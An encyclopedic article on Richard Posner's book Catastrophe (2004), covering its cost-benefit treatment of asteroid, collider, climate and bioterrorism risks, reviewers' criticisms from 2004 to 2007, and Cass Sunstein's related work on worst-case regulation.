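# The reception of Richard Posner's Catastrophe and its influence on writers about existential risk

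## What Posner argued in Catastrophe

*Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) is a book by the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner about disasters that could end civilization or kill everyone on Earth. Posner argues that societies spend too little on preventing such disasters, and that fairly ordinary economics is enough to show this. Reviews published between 2004 and 2007 were mixed. The book's readers since then include legal scholars who study worst cases and writers on existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

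Posner was a founder of law and economics, the school that explains and judges legal rules by their economic effects. He joined the Chicago law faculty in 1969, sat on the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit from 1981 to 2017, and died on November 10, 2026, aged 87, according to the University of Chicago Law School (2026).

Posner said that the book was inspired by Margaret Atwood's *Oryx and Crake* (2003), a novel about human extinction in a near future of bioterrorism and runaway technology. *Risky Business* (Rosen, 2004) repeats this account. Posner's argument was unexpected for a member of the law and economics school, which has often warned against government regulation, often on the basis of cost-benefit analysis. He used the same method to call for more government, a reversal that Wiener (2005), reviewing the book for the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*, found especially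 persuasive.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Posner uses "catastrophic risk" to mean a risk of very low or unknown probability whose worst case could end civilization, humanity or life on Earth. Wiener notes that even a pandemic on the scale of the 1918 influenza, which killed 20 to 40 million people, does not count for Posner as a true catastrophe. Posner did not always keep to this definition. In a 2005 article for Project Syndicate, *Coping with catastrophic risks*, he listed the 1918 influenza among the catastrophic risks. The summary of his lecture that year at the think tank Resources for the Future (*Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, 2005) extended the term to events that threaten "very large parts" of the world's population.

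Posner sorts the candidate catastrophes into four groups: natural disasters, scientific accidents, unintended side effects of human activity, and deliberate attacks. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), the most detailed review of the book, explains that he soon sets most of them aside. He considers earthquakes, volcanoes and natural pandemics too small, and he thinks self-replicating nanomachines and superintelligent machines are decades of scientific advance away. That leaves one main case in each group.

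The natural disaster is an asteroid strike. An object ten kilometers across, about the size of the one that probably wiped out the dinosaurs, hits the Earth every 50 to 100 million years. Such an impact would kill most or all people through fire, shock waves, tsunamis and years of dimmed sunlight.

Posner's example of a scientific accident was the creation of a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of strange matter that a particle accelerator might make by smashing heavy nuclei together. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract nearby nuclei, fuse with them and grow. If it stayed stable and negative as it grew, it would eventually turn the whole Earth into a dense sphere about 100 meters across. Physicists think each of those conditions is very unlikely, but two groups, one at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York and one at the European laboratory CERN, took the worry seriously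 enough to assess the risk around the time Brookhaven's new collider started up in 2000.

The side effect that worried Posner was abrupt climate change: the loss of the great ice sheets, a shutdown of the Atlantic currents that warm Europe, a runaway release of natural greenhouse gases, or even a sudden swing into global freezing. He judged that the gradual warming then projected for 2100, between 1.4 and 5.8°C, did not justify the cost of stopping it.

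The deliberate attack Posner considers is bioterrorism. Natural selection doesn't favor germs that kill off all their hosts, but an engineered germ need not have that limit. An attacker could in principle make one that is highly lethal, spreads easily through the air and lets carriers infect others for a long time before they fall ill.

### The argument in five premises

The four chapters of Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004) ask what the risks are, why so little is being done about them, how to evaluate them, and how to reduce them. The reasoning that runs through them comes to this:

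1. Catastrophic risks are real, and some of them are growing.
2. The public and its governments neglect them, for psychological and political reasons.
3. Economists can put a cost on them, however rough.
4. The costing shows that society spends too little on prevention.
5. Posner's remedies would reduce the risks.

A reader can grant that more money should go to prevention and still reject every remedy on his list.

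Posner attributes the growth in catastrophic risk to apocalyptic terrorism and the pace of science. He writes that dangerous technologies are becoming cheaper and easier to use, which brings them within reach of "small nations, terrorist gangs, and even individual psychopaths," in a passage that Clifford Geertz (2005) quotes at length in *The New York Review of Books*. The danger from asteroids, by contrast, is constant. Posner finds "a source of modest comfort" in the trend. In the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, he reasons that if the risk will be greater several decades from now than it is today, there is still time to prepare.

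Posner attributes the neglect of catastrophic risks partly to incentives. A disaster that comes once a century has about a one in ten chance of arriving during a politician's ten years in office, so a politician who skimps on precautions will probably face no consequences. Officials also have too many other matters before them to attend to every remote danger. Small and poor countries wait for large and rich ones to pay for protection that benefits everybody, and the rich ones hesitate to reward them for waiting. Posner gives all of these reasons in the Project Syndicate article.

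The other part is about how people think. According to *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Posner argues that disaster films have made the events easy to picture, but people struggle to grasp the probabilities, especially when there is no historical record from which to estimate a frequency. *Anti-Prognostication* (Stone, 2005) lists further causes from the book: science has done people so much good that they are quick to dismiss its dangers; few Americans know enough science to judge for themselves (only a third of adults in one survey Posner cites could say what a molecule is); and after a run of false prophecies, the public has stopped listening. In his lecture at Resources for the Future, Posner spoke of an "imagination cost", saying that these hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously."

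### Putting a price on extinction

Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's costs and benefits in money, weighting uncertain outcomes by their probability. Posner illustrated this weighting in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006) with the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. He reasoned that if a tsunami of that size drowns 250,000 people once a century, the average toll is 2,500 deaths a year, and that this figure must be compared with the yearly cost of sirens, warnings and evacuation drills.

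To convert deaths into dollars, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the money value of preventing one expected death, inferred from what people pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $70 to escape a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent, on average, one death. US agencies used the $7 million figure for health regulations when Posner wrote.

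Comparing costs and benefits that fall in different years also requires discounting them to their present value. At 3 percent a year, a rate that Posner uses, $100 due in ten years is worth about $74 now, and $100 due in a century is worth only about $5. The choice of rate therefore matters much more for slow disasters than for a strike that could come this year.

With these tools Posner prices the end of humanity. He counts the 6 billion people then alive and adds, arbitrarily, another 6 billion for the future generations who would never live. He values each at $50,000:

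12 billion lives × $50,000 = $600 trillion.

Posner valued each life at $50,000, far below the $1.5 million or so that Wiener thought a life might be worth in the world at large. Posner assumed that people will pay almost nothing to avoid very unlikely events, so he cut the usual value about a hundredfold wherever the chance of death fell below one in a million. He conceded that economic theory does not support the cut. But if precautions are worth their cost at $50,000 a life, the case for them is even stronger at any higher value. At $7 million a life, the 6 billion living people alone would come to $42 quadrillion, seventy times Posner's total of $600 trillion, which he called a minimum.

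### Working backwards to the odds

For most of these disasters nobody knows the probability, so the usual calculation (probability times loss) cannot start. Posner's way round this, which he called inverse cost-benefit analysis, is to divide what society spends each year against a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause:

implied yearly probability = yearly spending ÷ loss.

The result is the probability at which current spending would equal the expected loss. If the best scientific estimate is far higher, society is behaving as though the danger were much smaller than it is, and should spend more. Parson traces the idea to the negligence rule Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a person is at fault for omitting a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident times the harm. Posner had given that rule its economic interpretation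 in 1972. The comparison is crude because it ignores how far extra spending would lower the risk, and Posner offered it only for cases where the two probabilities are very far apart.

Asteroids are the clearest example because astronomers can estimate the true odds. NASA was then spending about $4 million a year, from a budget of more than $10 billion, to map large asteroids that come dangerously close. The first case is a ten-kilometer asteroid that kills everyone. Dividing $4 million by $600 trillion gives odds of 1 in 150 million, which Parson rounds to 1 in 100 million. The estimated odds are between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 100 million a year, so by this calculation the spending is about right.

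The result is very different for a two-kilometer asteroid, which might kill 1.5 billion people and has estimated odds of striking of about 1 in 250,000 a year. Because those odds are higher than one in a million, Posner returns to a conventional value of life, here $2 million, and because humanity survives, he adds nothing for future generations. The loss is $3 quadrillion, five times the figure for extinction, purely because the two calculations value a life so differently. The annual budget of $4 million would equal the expected loss if the yearly odds were 1 in 750 million, which Parson rounds to 1 in 800 million. The estimated odds are some three thousand times higher, and they give an average of 6,000 deaths and an expected loss of $12 billion a year.

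Posner presented nearly the same calculation in his 2005 lecture. *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, the report in *Reason*, gives the $3 quadrillion loss and implied odds of 1 in 769 million, which correspond to spending of $3.9 million. But it puts the estimated odds at 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million. Those look like the odds for the ten-kilometer object, and 1 in 250,000 agrees much better with the record of past impacts. Even on the lecture's numbers, the spending would be too low by a factor of roughly eight to fifteen.

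He applied the method to bioterrorism and abrupt warming as well. The table gives the exact divisions.

| Disaster | Loss | Yearly spending | Implied yearly odds | Estimated yearly odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km asteroid, human extinction | $600 trillion | $4 million | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 50–100 million |
| 2 km asteroid, 1.5 billion deaths | $3 quadrillion | $4 million | 1 in 750 million | 1 in 250,000 |
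| Bioterrorist attack, 100 million American deaths | $1 quadrillion | $2 billion | 1 in 500,000 | "much higher," no figure |
| Abrupt warming, US losses | $66.6 trillion | $1.7 billion | 1 in 39,000 | higher, no figure |

Posner values the bioterrorism loss at $7 million for each of 100 million lives, plus $300 trillion for pain and other harms. He values the warming loss as the present value of a permanent 20 percent cut in output. Both the book and the lecture gave the implied odds for warming as 1 in 388,000, which Parson identified as an error of a factor of ten. The correction slightly weakens Posner's argument, because the real probability must now exceed a figure ten times higher to show underspending. For both threats, Posner relies on his own judgment to conclude that the real probability exceeds the implied one.

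By Posner's count, nobody was spending anything to avoid a strangelet disaster, so he ran an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of the collider. In what he called a "wild guess," he valued its research at $250 million a year. Over ten years, discounted at 3 percent and net of the project's $1.7 billion cost, that leaves a gain of about $400 million. He then assumed a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of disaster, which lies between the upper bounds that the two laboratory groups had published. One ten-millionth of $600 trillion is $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the decade. Subtracting this turns the gain into a loss of $100 million, so the collider fails the test.

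The precautionary principle is the family of rules that call for action against a possible serious harm before the science is settled. Posner dismissed the original principle as "too squishy" and offered a modest version, arguing that people in rich countries gain little happiness from further consumption, so added wealth is unlikely to make up for an added risk of catastrophe. He knew that many of his numbers were shaky. He admitted that cost-benefit analysis of these risks runs into many difficulties, but he thought it could still clear away the "psychological and political fogs" that surround them.

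### The proposals

Posner's remedies start with the law because he did not think scientists could be left to manage the danger when their "goal is knowledge, not safety." He wanted more lawyers and judges to become as comfortable with science as antitrust lawyers already were with economics, so that they could work with experts without being experts themselves.

He proposed a science court staffed by such lawyers, and a federally funded Center for Catastrophic-Risk Assessment and Response. A federal board would review dangerous research projects and, according to *Mises Daily*, weigh the costs and benefits of each. A heavy tax on greenhouse-gas emissions would push industry toward cleaner technology, and an international environmental protection agency would enforce standards set by treaty. To counter bioterrorism, he suggested an international bioweapons agency, a much stronger Interpol,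 limits on some civil liberties and, as quoted in The Complete Review's *Catastrophe*, a "restriction on advanced study of science by foreigners" in the United States. He also backed new telescopes to find asteroids, and was willing to see the riskier accelerator experiments cancelled or modified. Stone adds that Posner meant these as hypothetical measures for discussion and did not ask for immediate action.

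Posner defended the emissions tax on economic grounds. He argued that it would distort the economy only slightly in the short run, because people and firms can do little to cut their use of fossil fuels quickly. They can cut it much further over decades, and the tax would give inventors a reason to develop ways of doing so. Posner did not say how high the tax should be.

Posner defended limits on liberty by analogy with war. Democracies at war accept conscription, censorship and intrusive surveillance. He thought the degree of danger justified these measures, rather than the legal status of war, which a lawyer might cite, and that a handful of terrorists with modern science might now be more dangerous than an enemy nation. He also doubted that a stay at an American university had cured all foreign students of "rabid anti-Americanism." WBUR's radio page *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005) describes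 him as open even to torture "to root out terrorists."

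## How reviewers judged the argument, 2004 to 2007

Most reviewers accepted Posner's first two premises, that the risks are real and that people neglect them. Fewer accepted the dollar values he used or his test for whether society spends too little on preventing catastrophes, and almost none liked all of his remedies.

### Are the risks real?

Parson, then a professor at the University of Michigan, found this part of the case persuasive and expected more such risks to appear, because scientific advances drive three of Posner's four main examples. The Princeton philosopher Peter Singer complained in *The New York Times Book Review* that the book was repetitive but advised readers to take its message seriously (quoted in The Complete Review). Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, thought Posner's disasters more worrying than the gradual loss of forests or fisheries. Scarcity usually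 has early signs, such as rising prices, that give institutions time to react, while an asteroid or a strangelet may come without warning.

Reviewers objected to two of Posner's four examples. Parson pointed out that abrupt warming does not meet Posner's own definition of a catastrophe, because civilization would survive the 20 percent loss of output that Posner assumed. But Parson also doubted that people who worry about collider accidents at odds of one in a billion or less can rule out a civilization-ending change in climate at the same odds. He suspected that climate scientists avoid the subject partly because discussing unlikely extremes can damage their careers.

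He also questioned the focus on extreme disasters, since most of the expected harm from warming and bioterrorism may come from medium-sized ones. Suppose an attack that kills 10 million people has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, and one that kills all 6 billion has a 1 in a million chance. The first would kill an average of 100,000 people a year and the second 6,000.

Of Posner's scenarios, the strangelet disaster fared worst with reviewers. Hemel asked several Harvard physicists about the danger for *The End of the World As We Know It?* in *The Harvard Crimson*, and they put it at essentially zero. One of them argued that energetic cosmic rays have struck the Moon for a very long time without turning it into strange matter. Posner had anticipated this argument, writing that a cosmic ray tends to scatter the nuclei of a fixed target, so they are less likely to clump together than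 nuclei that collide head-on. His answer weakens the comparison with the Moon but gives no reason to expect a disaster, and Parson reports that later theoretical work had strengthened the case that one is impossible.

Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, was the most optimistic. He argued that technology and better institutions had made people far more able to handle plagues, asteroids and climate change than even 50 years earlier, so a catastrophe was very unlikely to wipe out humanity. In an article for Project Syndicate, Posner argued that it is not rational to ignore a disaster just because it is unlikely. Bailey may well be right about the trend, but Posner's argument requires only that a small risk remain.

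### Do people neglect them?

Wiener found a small piece of evidence for the neglect of catastrophic risks in Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005), which he was also reviewing. Diamond assumes in it that an asteroid collision is beyond human control. But Wiener also cited research by the psychologist Paul Slovic and others, who found that people sometimes neglect routine risks and overrate rare, dreaded ones. Posner's argument depends on nearly the opposite tendency, and he mentions this complication himself in his third chapter.

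Posner dismissed the claim that the public overestimates threats such as terrorism. Rosen, a law professor at George Washington University, offered a counterexample. In a poll after the attacks of September 11, 2001, respondents put their chance of being personally hurt by terrorists within a year at 20 percent. Rosen calculated that this would require an attack of the same size nearly every day. His estimate is too low, since daily attacks of that size would kill about one million people a year, and a fifth of Americans is more than 50 million.

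Parson explains that people tend to ignore very small probabilities, but tend to exaggerate a danger that is unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded. The claim that people neglect unlikely catastrophes is therefore weakest for terrorism, where Posner wanted the most drastic measures.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who studies how people judge risks, was uneasy about Posner's use of research from his field. Fischhoff often read the research differently, and he thought Posner seemed to give equal weight to sources of very different quality. He asked writers from outside the field to make clear whether a claim comes from a pooled analysis of all the studies on a question, a single experiment or a partisan polemic. Stone noticed that Posner had changed his position. Posner had criticized behavioral economics, which brings psychology into economics, and had once written that rats are at least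 as rational as people, but his explanation for the neglect of catastrophic risks now relied on human mistakes.

Fischhoff did credit Posner with addressing the well-documented mistake of looking at decisions one at a time. Perhaps one car trip in 5 million ends in a fatal accident, but people make so many trips that about one American in 100 dies in traffic. Similarly, several improbable catastrophes can add up to a risk worth planning for.

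His main objection was more basic: nobody can know that society does too little about these risks without knowing how large they are. Posner's inverse cost-benefit analysis only partly answers this, because someone must still estimate the true odds independently. Astronomers can do that for asteroids, but nobody had done it for bioterrorism or abrupt warming.

### Can economists price the loss?

Parson called the hundredfold cut in the value of life Posner's strangest proposal. People already pay less to avoid smaller risks. At $5 million a life, a person would pay $5 to escape a one-in-a-million chance of death and 50 cents to escape a one-in-ten-million chance. Posner's cut further reduces the 50 cents to half a cent.

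Posner gave three reasons for placing a lower value on life when risks are tiny, and Parson rejected them all. The first was that studies of how people trade money for safety do not cover such risks. Parson replied that they hardly could, since the sums would be a few dollars or less, and that a gap in the data is no evidence for a lower value. The second was that people ignore small risks, but Posner acknowledged a few paragraphs later that they exaggerate some of them. Third, he argued by analogy that because the price people put on a given amount of risk changes when the danger is very high, it may also change when the danger is very low. Parson answered that in consistent models of choice, the value of life becomes constant for all risks below about one in a thousand.

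Hemel reports that Singer called the lower value "bizarre," but Hemel found it fairly intuitive. Most people would demand an enormous sum to play Russian roulette, yet at some point they stop paying for a slightly better seat belt. That seems true of how people behave. But Posner attributes this behavior to people's difficulty in grasping tiny probabilities, and he wants cost-benefit analysis to correct that weakness, so it is odd to bring the same mistake into the analysis by using the lower value.

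Wiener and Parson both accepted Posner's defense that a low value only makes his conclusion harder to reach. Wiener thought even the higher totals were incomplete, because losing all of humanity differs in kind from losing a very large number of people.

The defense covers the value of a life but none of the other guesses, which determine the result in the collider case. The $100 million loss that Posner found depends on his yearly odds of 1 in 10 million. He chose those odds with the help of an early draft of the Brookhaven study, whose middle figure was 1 in 5 million. Brookhaven later revised this figure to 1 in 500,000. The table repeats Posner's calculation with each of the published bounds.

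| Yearly odds of disaster | Origin | Expected loss over ten years | Net value of the collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | Brookhaven, highest case | $100 billion | −$100 billion |
| 1 in 500,000 | Brookhaven, middle case | $10 billion | −$10 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | Posner's choice | $500 million | −$100 million |
| 1 in 500 million | CERN | $10 million | +$400 million |
| 1 in 500 billion | Brookhaven, lowest case | $10,000 | +$400 million |

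At CERN's bound on the risk, the collider easily passes the cost-benefit test. But Parson estimates that a conventional value of life would raise the cost of extinction 40 to 100 times. The expected cost would then rise from $10 million to between $400 million and $1 billion, enough to cancel the gain again. The estimate of the benefit is just as uncertain. If the research is worth $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the project roughly breaks even before the risk of disaster is counted, and Posner later says that the true benefit might be close to zero.

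Other reviewers had the same complaint about the book as a whole. Allison (2005) wrote in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a review for *The Washington Post*, that Posner's "heroic but arbitrary assumptions" left his conclusions unpersuasive. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, in *The New York Review of Books*, accused him of estimating danger by "sheer postulation." Rosen cited Posner's suggestion that Congress could just be told that closing the collider would remove a 1-in-10-million chance of destroying the world and would cost about $2.1 billion in lost benefits. He asked why the elaborate calculations were needed if those facts were enough.

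Parson and Fischhoff both gave partial answers. Parson thought the exercise forces people to ask what a collider is worth to society, and reminds scientists that the public may control research that it pays for and that endangers it. He did not expect the numbers to settle the matter, because people who disagree about the collider disagree about how much danger the pursuit of knowledge justifies. Fischhoff understood Posner to be using economics to inform decisions, not dictate them. Economics can still raise useful questions, such as whether to discount future lives the way people discount future income.

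Posner's own confidence in the method may have wavered. During an online chat with Posner hosted by *The Washington Post* in December 2005, a reader suggested that cars were a greater threat to him than terrorists. In *Posner forgets himself again*, the sociologist Healy (2005) took Posner's reply to mean that he no longer thought probabilities could deal with radical uncertainty.

### Does society spend too little?

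Parson's technical objection is that inverse cost-benefit analysis compares total spending with the total expected loss. The right amount to spend depends on something else, namely how much the next dollar reduces the risk. Suppose that spending *E* lowers the probability *P* of a fixed loss *L* according to

P = kE^(−a),

where *k* is a constant and *a* measures how well spending works. When *a* is 1, a 1 percent increase in spending lowers the probability by about 1 percent. When *a* is 0.1, it lowers the probability by only about 0.1 percent.

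Society does best when it minimizes the sum of what it spends and what it expects to lose, *E* + *PL*. At the minimum, one more dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens when

E/L = aP.

Posner's method takes *E/L* as the implied probability and compares it with *P*. The two should match only if *a* equals 1.

For example, a disaster that would cost $1 quadrillion and has yearly odds of 1 in 100,000 carries an expected loss of $10 billion a year. If *a* is 0.1, the best level of spending is $1 billion. If society spent that amount, someone applying Posner's method would divide $1 billion by $1 quadrillion and get implied odds of 1 in a million. Because the true odds are ten times higher, they would wrongly conclude that society spends too little.

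The method can be much further off in extreme cases. The right amount to spend on prevention is zero if nothing can reduce the risk, however terrible the disaster, and it may be far below the expected loss if a cheap measure would eliminate the risk. Parson was fairly forgiving about this because Posner used the method only where the two probabilities were very far apart.

Posner's argument deserves more leniency when the gap between the estimated and implied odds is larger. For the two-kilometer asteroid, the estimated odds are about 3,000 times the implied odds. Current spending would be right only if *a* were as low as 1/3,000, so Posner's conclusion looks safe. Parson guessed that the odds of a catastrophic bioterrorist attack were between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 a year, which is 50 to 5,000 times the implied odds. That also suggests doing more, but only if his guess is sound and more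 spending would help.

The result for warming is different. Posner had left out about $3 billion a year that the United States spent on climate technology. Parson added this, moved the disaster a few decades into the future, and got implied odds of about 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1 percent over a century. That falls within his own range for the true odds, which ran from 1 in 1,000 to several percent over the century. Spending might therefore be about right, or up to ten times too low on the most cautious assumptions. The gap is small enough that the value of *a* could easily determine whether spending is too low.

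Bailey made a related complaint, that Posner had counted only the $2 billion for biodefense research as spending against bioterrorism. Bailey wanted to add intelligence work, military action against terrorists, medical biotechnology and even the communications networks that would warn people of an attack. He guessed that including all of these would put the implied odds between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. But for a loss of $1 quadrillion, those odds correspond to spending of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and the upper figure is more than the US defense budget at the time. Bailey probably counted too much, but there is no obvious place to stop. The problem would matter less if Posner had asked what an extra dollar of biodefense would achieve.

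Wiener raised two further problems, the first of which is how to rank the threats. The number of disasters people can imagine grows without limit as they consider lower probabilities. If they also value the end of all life at infinity, every scenario combines a tiny probability with an infinite loss, and they have almost no way to set priorities. They could consider only the plausible scenarios, but then they risk dismissing unlikely dangers, which is the mistake Posner set out to correct. Posner avoided the infinities by putting a finite price on extinction, and he accepted that analyzing extremely improbable risks may cost more than it is worth.

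The other problem is that a precaution against one catastrophe may cause another. A tax on greenhouse gases might push the world toward an energy source with a small catastrophic risk of its own. An attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into many pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. Posner mentions such side effects briefly and treats them as one more item in a cost-benefit analysis. Wiener wanted governments to compare whole sets of risks and look for measures that reduce several at once. He thought it would be ironic to try to prevent unlikely disasters while ignoring the unlikely disasters those efforts might cause.

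*The economics of catastrophe*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted Rosen's attack at length but still leaned toward the view that societies spend too little on protection against large catastrophes.

### What about the remedies?

Rosen thought Posner was "addicted to the rule of experts." People disagree about risk partly because some look at how unlikely a threat is, and others at how bad it could be or whether it might harm children. Rosen argued that only political negotiation could resolve such differences, and that an expert science court or a federal review board would merely avoid them. He also saw little chance that the United States would adopt most of the proposals. Stone had a similar worry that regulators might not use cost-benefit analysis even when economists recommend it. He cited an old study of American water policy in which officials had ignored economists'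 advice and chosen wasteful schemes.

Geertz made a more fundamental criticism. He wrote that Posner's world contains only individuals who pursue goals and calculate, sometimes badly. It has little room for the societies in which disasters happen. His example was the Indian Ocean tsunami, which drew world powers into a separatist conflict in Sumatra and a civil war in Sri Lanka. He thought people would learn more about controlling disasters from close studies of particular ones than from Posner's scenarios. Such studies may be more useful for planning a response than for estimating the odds of something that has never happened.

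On liberty and security, Parson was more sympathetic to Posner than most reviewers were. He agreed that some limits on scientific and civil freedom might be justified, and added that civil libertarians should want protection too, because a catastrophic attack would surely lead to much harsher restrictions. But he found Posner one-sided for criticizing defenders of liberty who ignore danger without noticing that defenders of security often ignore liberty. Posner also left lost freedoms out of the burdens society was already bearing. Parson thought that weighing liberty against security properly would require secret information about which measures work, so some of it would have to be done out of public view, and he did not know whom to trust with that.

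He concluded that cost-benefit analysis suits asteroids and climate change, where the aim is to buy safety at a reasonable price. He thought it much less suited to colliders and bioterrorism, where people must decide what kind of society they want. Posner's own practice supports this, since he stopped calculating when he reached terrorism and, as Rosen observed, could put no figure on the costs and benefits of torture or on the value of privacy. Rosen thought that calculation was possible for some security measures and could favor liberty. For example, critics of a US plan to search travelers' data for signs of terrorism had pointed out that a 1 percent error rate among 300 million travelers would wrongly flag 3 million of them.

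The harshest review appeared in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, and Mises Daily reproduced it as *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006). The reviewer objected that every one of Posner's remedies enlarges the state, which he considered the greatest danger, since governments killed at least 170 million of their own people in the twentieth century. He ridiculed pricing humanity at $600 trillion. To solve the strangelet problem, he proposed ending public funding for the collider, which no private company would have much reason to build. Posner had dismissed privatization as politically unrealistic, but the reviewer doubted that scientists were such a powerful interest group. Posner had also rejected nuclear power as politically infeasible, and the reviewer asked whether voters would like a heavy emissions tax any better.

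Not all libertarians agreed. Reason's *Earth Killers From Outer Space*, published shortly before Bailey's article, presents asteroid defense as a proper job for government because nobody can protect one city from a global disaster without protecting its neighbors too, so few individuals would pay for protection voluntarily. The article starts from Posner's figure of $70 for avoiding a 1-in-100,000 risk. The yearly chance of dying in a large asteroid strike was about 1 in 2 million, which makes protection worth $3.50 a person, or about $1 billion for the whole country. Even with Posner's hundredfold cut, the sum would be about $10 million, compared with the $4 million NASA was spending.

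Wiener thought the most important quality of both Posner's and Diamond's books was that serious, thoughtful people were saying that worrying about disaster "is not crazy." He cared less about the particular risks and remedies. The public usually took people who predicted doom for fanatics of the left or right, and Hollywood had made the threat of asteroids look silly. Posner was harder to dismiss because he was a conservative judge known for skepticism about regulation.

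## Cass Sunstein and the legal debate on worst cases

Cass Sunstein, then Posner's colleague on the Chicago law faculty, reviewed *Catastrophe* soon after it appeared and returned to its subject in a law review article and a book. He had already written two books on risk regulation and cost-benefit analysis, but Posner's examples pushed him to think about what regulators should do when nobody knows the odds.

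### The review-essay of 2005

Sunstein (2005) discussed Posner's book in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, along with Adam Burgess's study of public fears about mobile phones and *Priceless*, in which Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling oppose putting a price on life. He thanked Posner for comments on a draft.

Ackerman and Heinzerling argue that the extra pay for dangerous jobs is a poor measure of what safety is worth, because many workers know little about the dangers or have no better job to take. They also object to discounting. At the 7 percent rate that US agencies had long used, preventing 1,000 fatal cancers twenty years from now counts the same as preventing 260 today. They prefer the precautionary principle and would rather waste some money than risk the worst case, as the United States did with its military spending in the Cold War.

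Sunstein thought that the precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids the measures it requires, because precautions carry risks too. A ban on the pesticide DDT protects birds, but in poor countries it removes what appeared to be the most effective way to fight malaria. In a footnote he made an exception for Posner's subject, because precautions against extinction are unlikely to create an equally serious risk. Wiener's example of a deflected asteroid that breaks into many pieces suggests that the exception may not always hold.

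Sunstein agreed with Posner that numbers were needed, but he also named three limits on cost-benefit analysis. One concerns who pays. Suppose a rule to clean up drinking water costs $100 a person, and each person would pay $80 for the added safety. If they must pay the full $100, the rule makes them worse off. If they pay only $70 and the water company pays the rest, each person gains $10 and the company loses $30 a person. The rule still fails the cost-benefit test by $20 a person, but Sunstein thought it might be justified if the people who gain are poor and the people who lose are rich.

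Sunstein also argued that people are citizens as well as consumers, and that a decent society does not decide how much racial discrimination to allow by adding up what employers would pay to discriminate. He thought the protection of endangered species was likewise a moral question for public debate. Both of these limits are responses to Ackerman and Heinzerling and have little to do with Posner.

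When regulators cannot assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, they cannot calculate an expected loss. Sunstein suggested that they might then follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" that would apply this rule to potential catastrophes of unknown probability. He wrote that Posner's treatment "points to" such a principle, although Posner "does not spell out the argument."

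Sunstein took the argument mostly from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who had adapted it from John Rawls. Gardiner thought maximin was justified when an outcome could be catastrophic, nobody can assign it a probability, and people care little about what they give up to avoid it. He added that the threat must be at least minimally plausible. Sunstein dropped the requirement that people care little about what they give up. He reasoned that everyone already agrees on avoiding a catastrophe when doing so requires almost no sacrifice, so the principle is useful only if it also covers precautions that require a significant one.

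### His verdict on Posner

Sunstein reported Posner's collider calculation with little criticism, though he agreed with Posner that the estimate of the research's value was a "wild guess." (He described the collider as a proposal, but it was already running.) He was more critical of Posner on climate change.

The economist William Nordhaus had estimated the total cost of global warming at $4 trillion in present value. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' emissions, would have prevented only $108 billion of this, at a cost of between $59 billion and $884 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. Most economists therefore thought that the treaty failed a cost-benefit test. Posner replied that these figures left out abrupt warming, which he thought could not be assigned a probability, and the new technology that regulation might force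 into existence. He also argued that modest emission cuts now are like "purchasing an option" because they make it cheaper to stop warming later if it turns out to be dangerous.

Sunstein found Posner's case for some tax on carbon emissions convincing. But he complained that Posner, "a firm defender of quantification," gave too few numbers here. He wanted to know how much the tax would cost, how far it would cut emissions, and what higher energy prices would do to the poor.

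Sunstein also suspected that catastrophic warming was unlikely, and that Posner was therefore wrong to say it had no assignable probability. This is hard to reconcile with his own principle, because if regulators can say the probability is low, they are no longer in the situation for which he recommended maximin. He still thought the principle "plausibly" covered global warming, and he admitted he was far from an expert on the science.

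Sunstein did not discuss inverse cost-benefit analysis, Posner's own way of coping with unknown odds. The omission is surprising because the method addresses the same problem as the Anti-Catastrophe Principle.

### The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle

Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (*Cornell Law Review*, 2006) cites Posner and develops the idea under a new name, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators should take special precautions against the worst cases when catastrophic outcomes are possible.

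Sunstein gave three grounds for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. A 1-in-100,000 chance of 200 million deaths amounts to 2,000 expected deaths, which few people would dismiss if they came from an ordinary hazard. Politicians also delay, because the costs of a precaution come at once and the benefits may come long after they have left office. Posner had made much the same two points in explaining why societies neglect catastrophes. Officials could correct both failings by doing his kind of calculation and acting on it.

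Sunstein's approach departs from Posner's over the distinction between risk, where people can assign probabilities to the outcomes, and uncertainty, where they cannot. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921.

Suppose a government can spend $10 billion to rule out a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. If the odds of the disaster are 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 billion, so cost-benefit analysis favors doing nothing. If nobody knows the odds, a government that follows maximin compares only the worst outcomes, $10 billion spent and $10 trillion lost, and pays for the precaution. Posner would instead divide $10 billion by $10 trillion, get 1 in 1,000, and ask whether the true odds were clearly higher or lower than that. His method requires at least a rough judgment about the odds, which maximin does not, but a government following maximin would have to pay for the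 precaution even if it cost $9 trillion.

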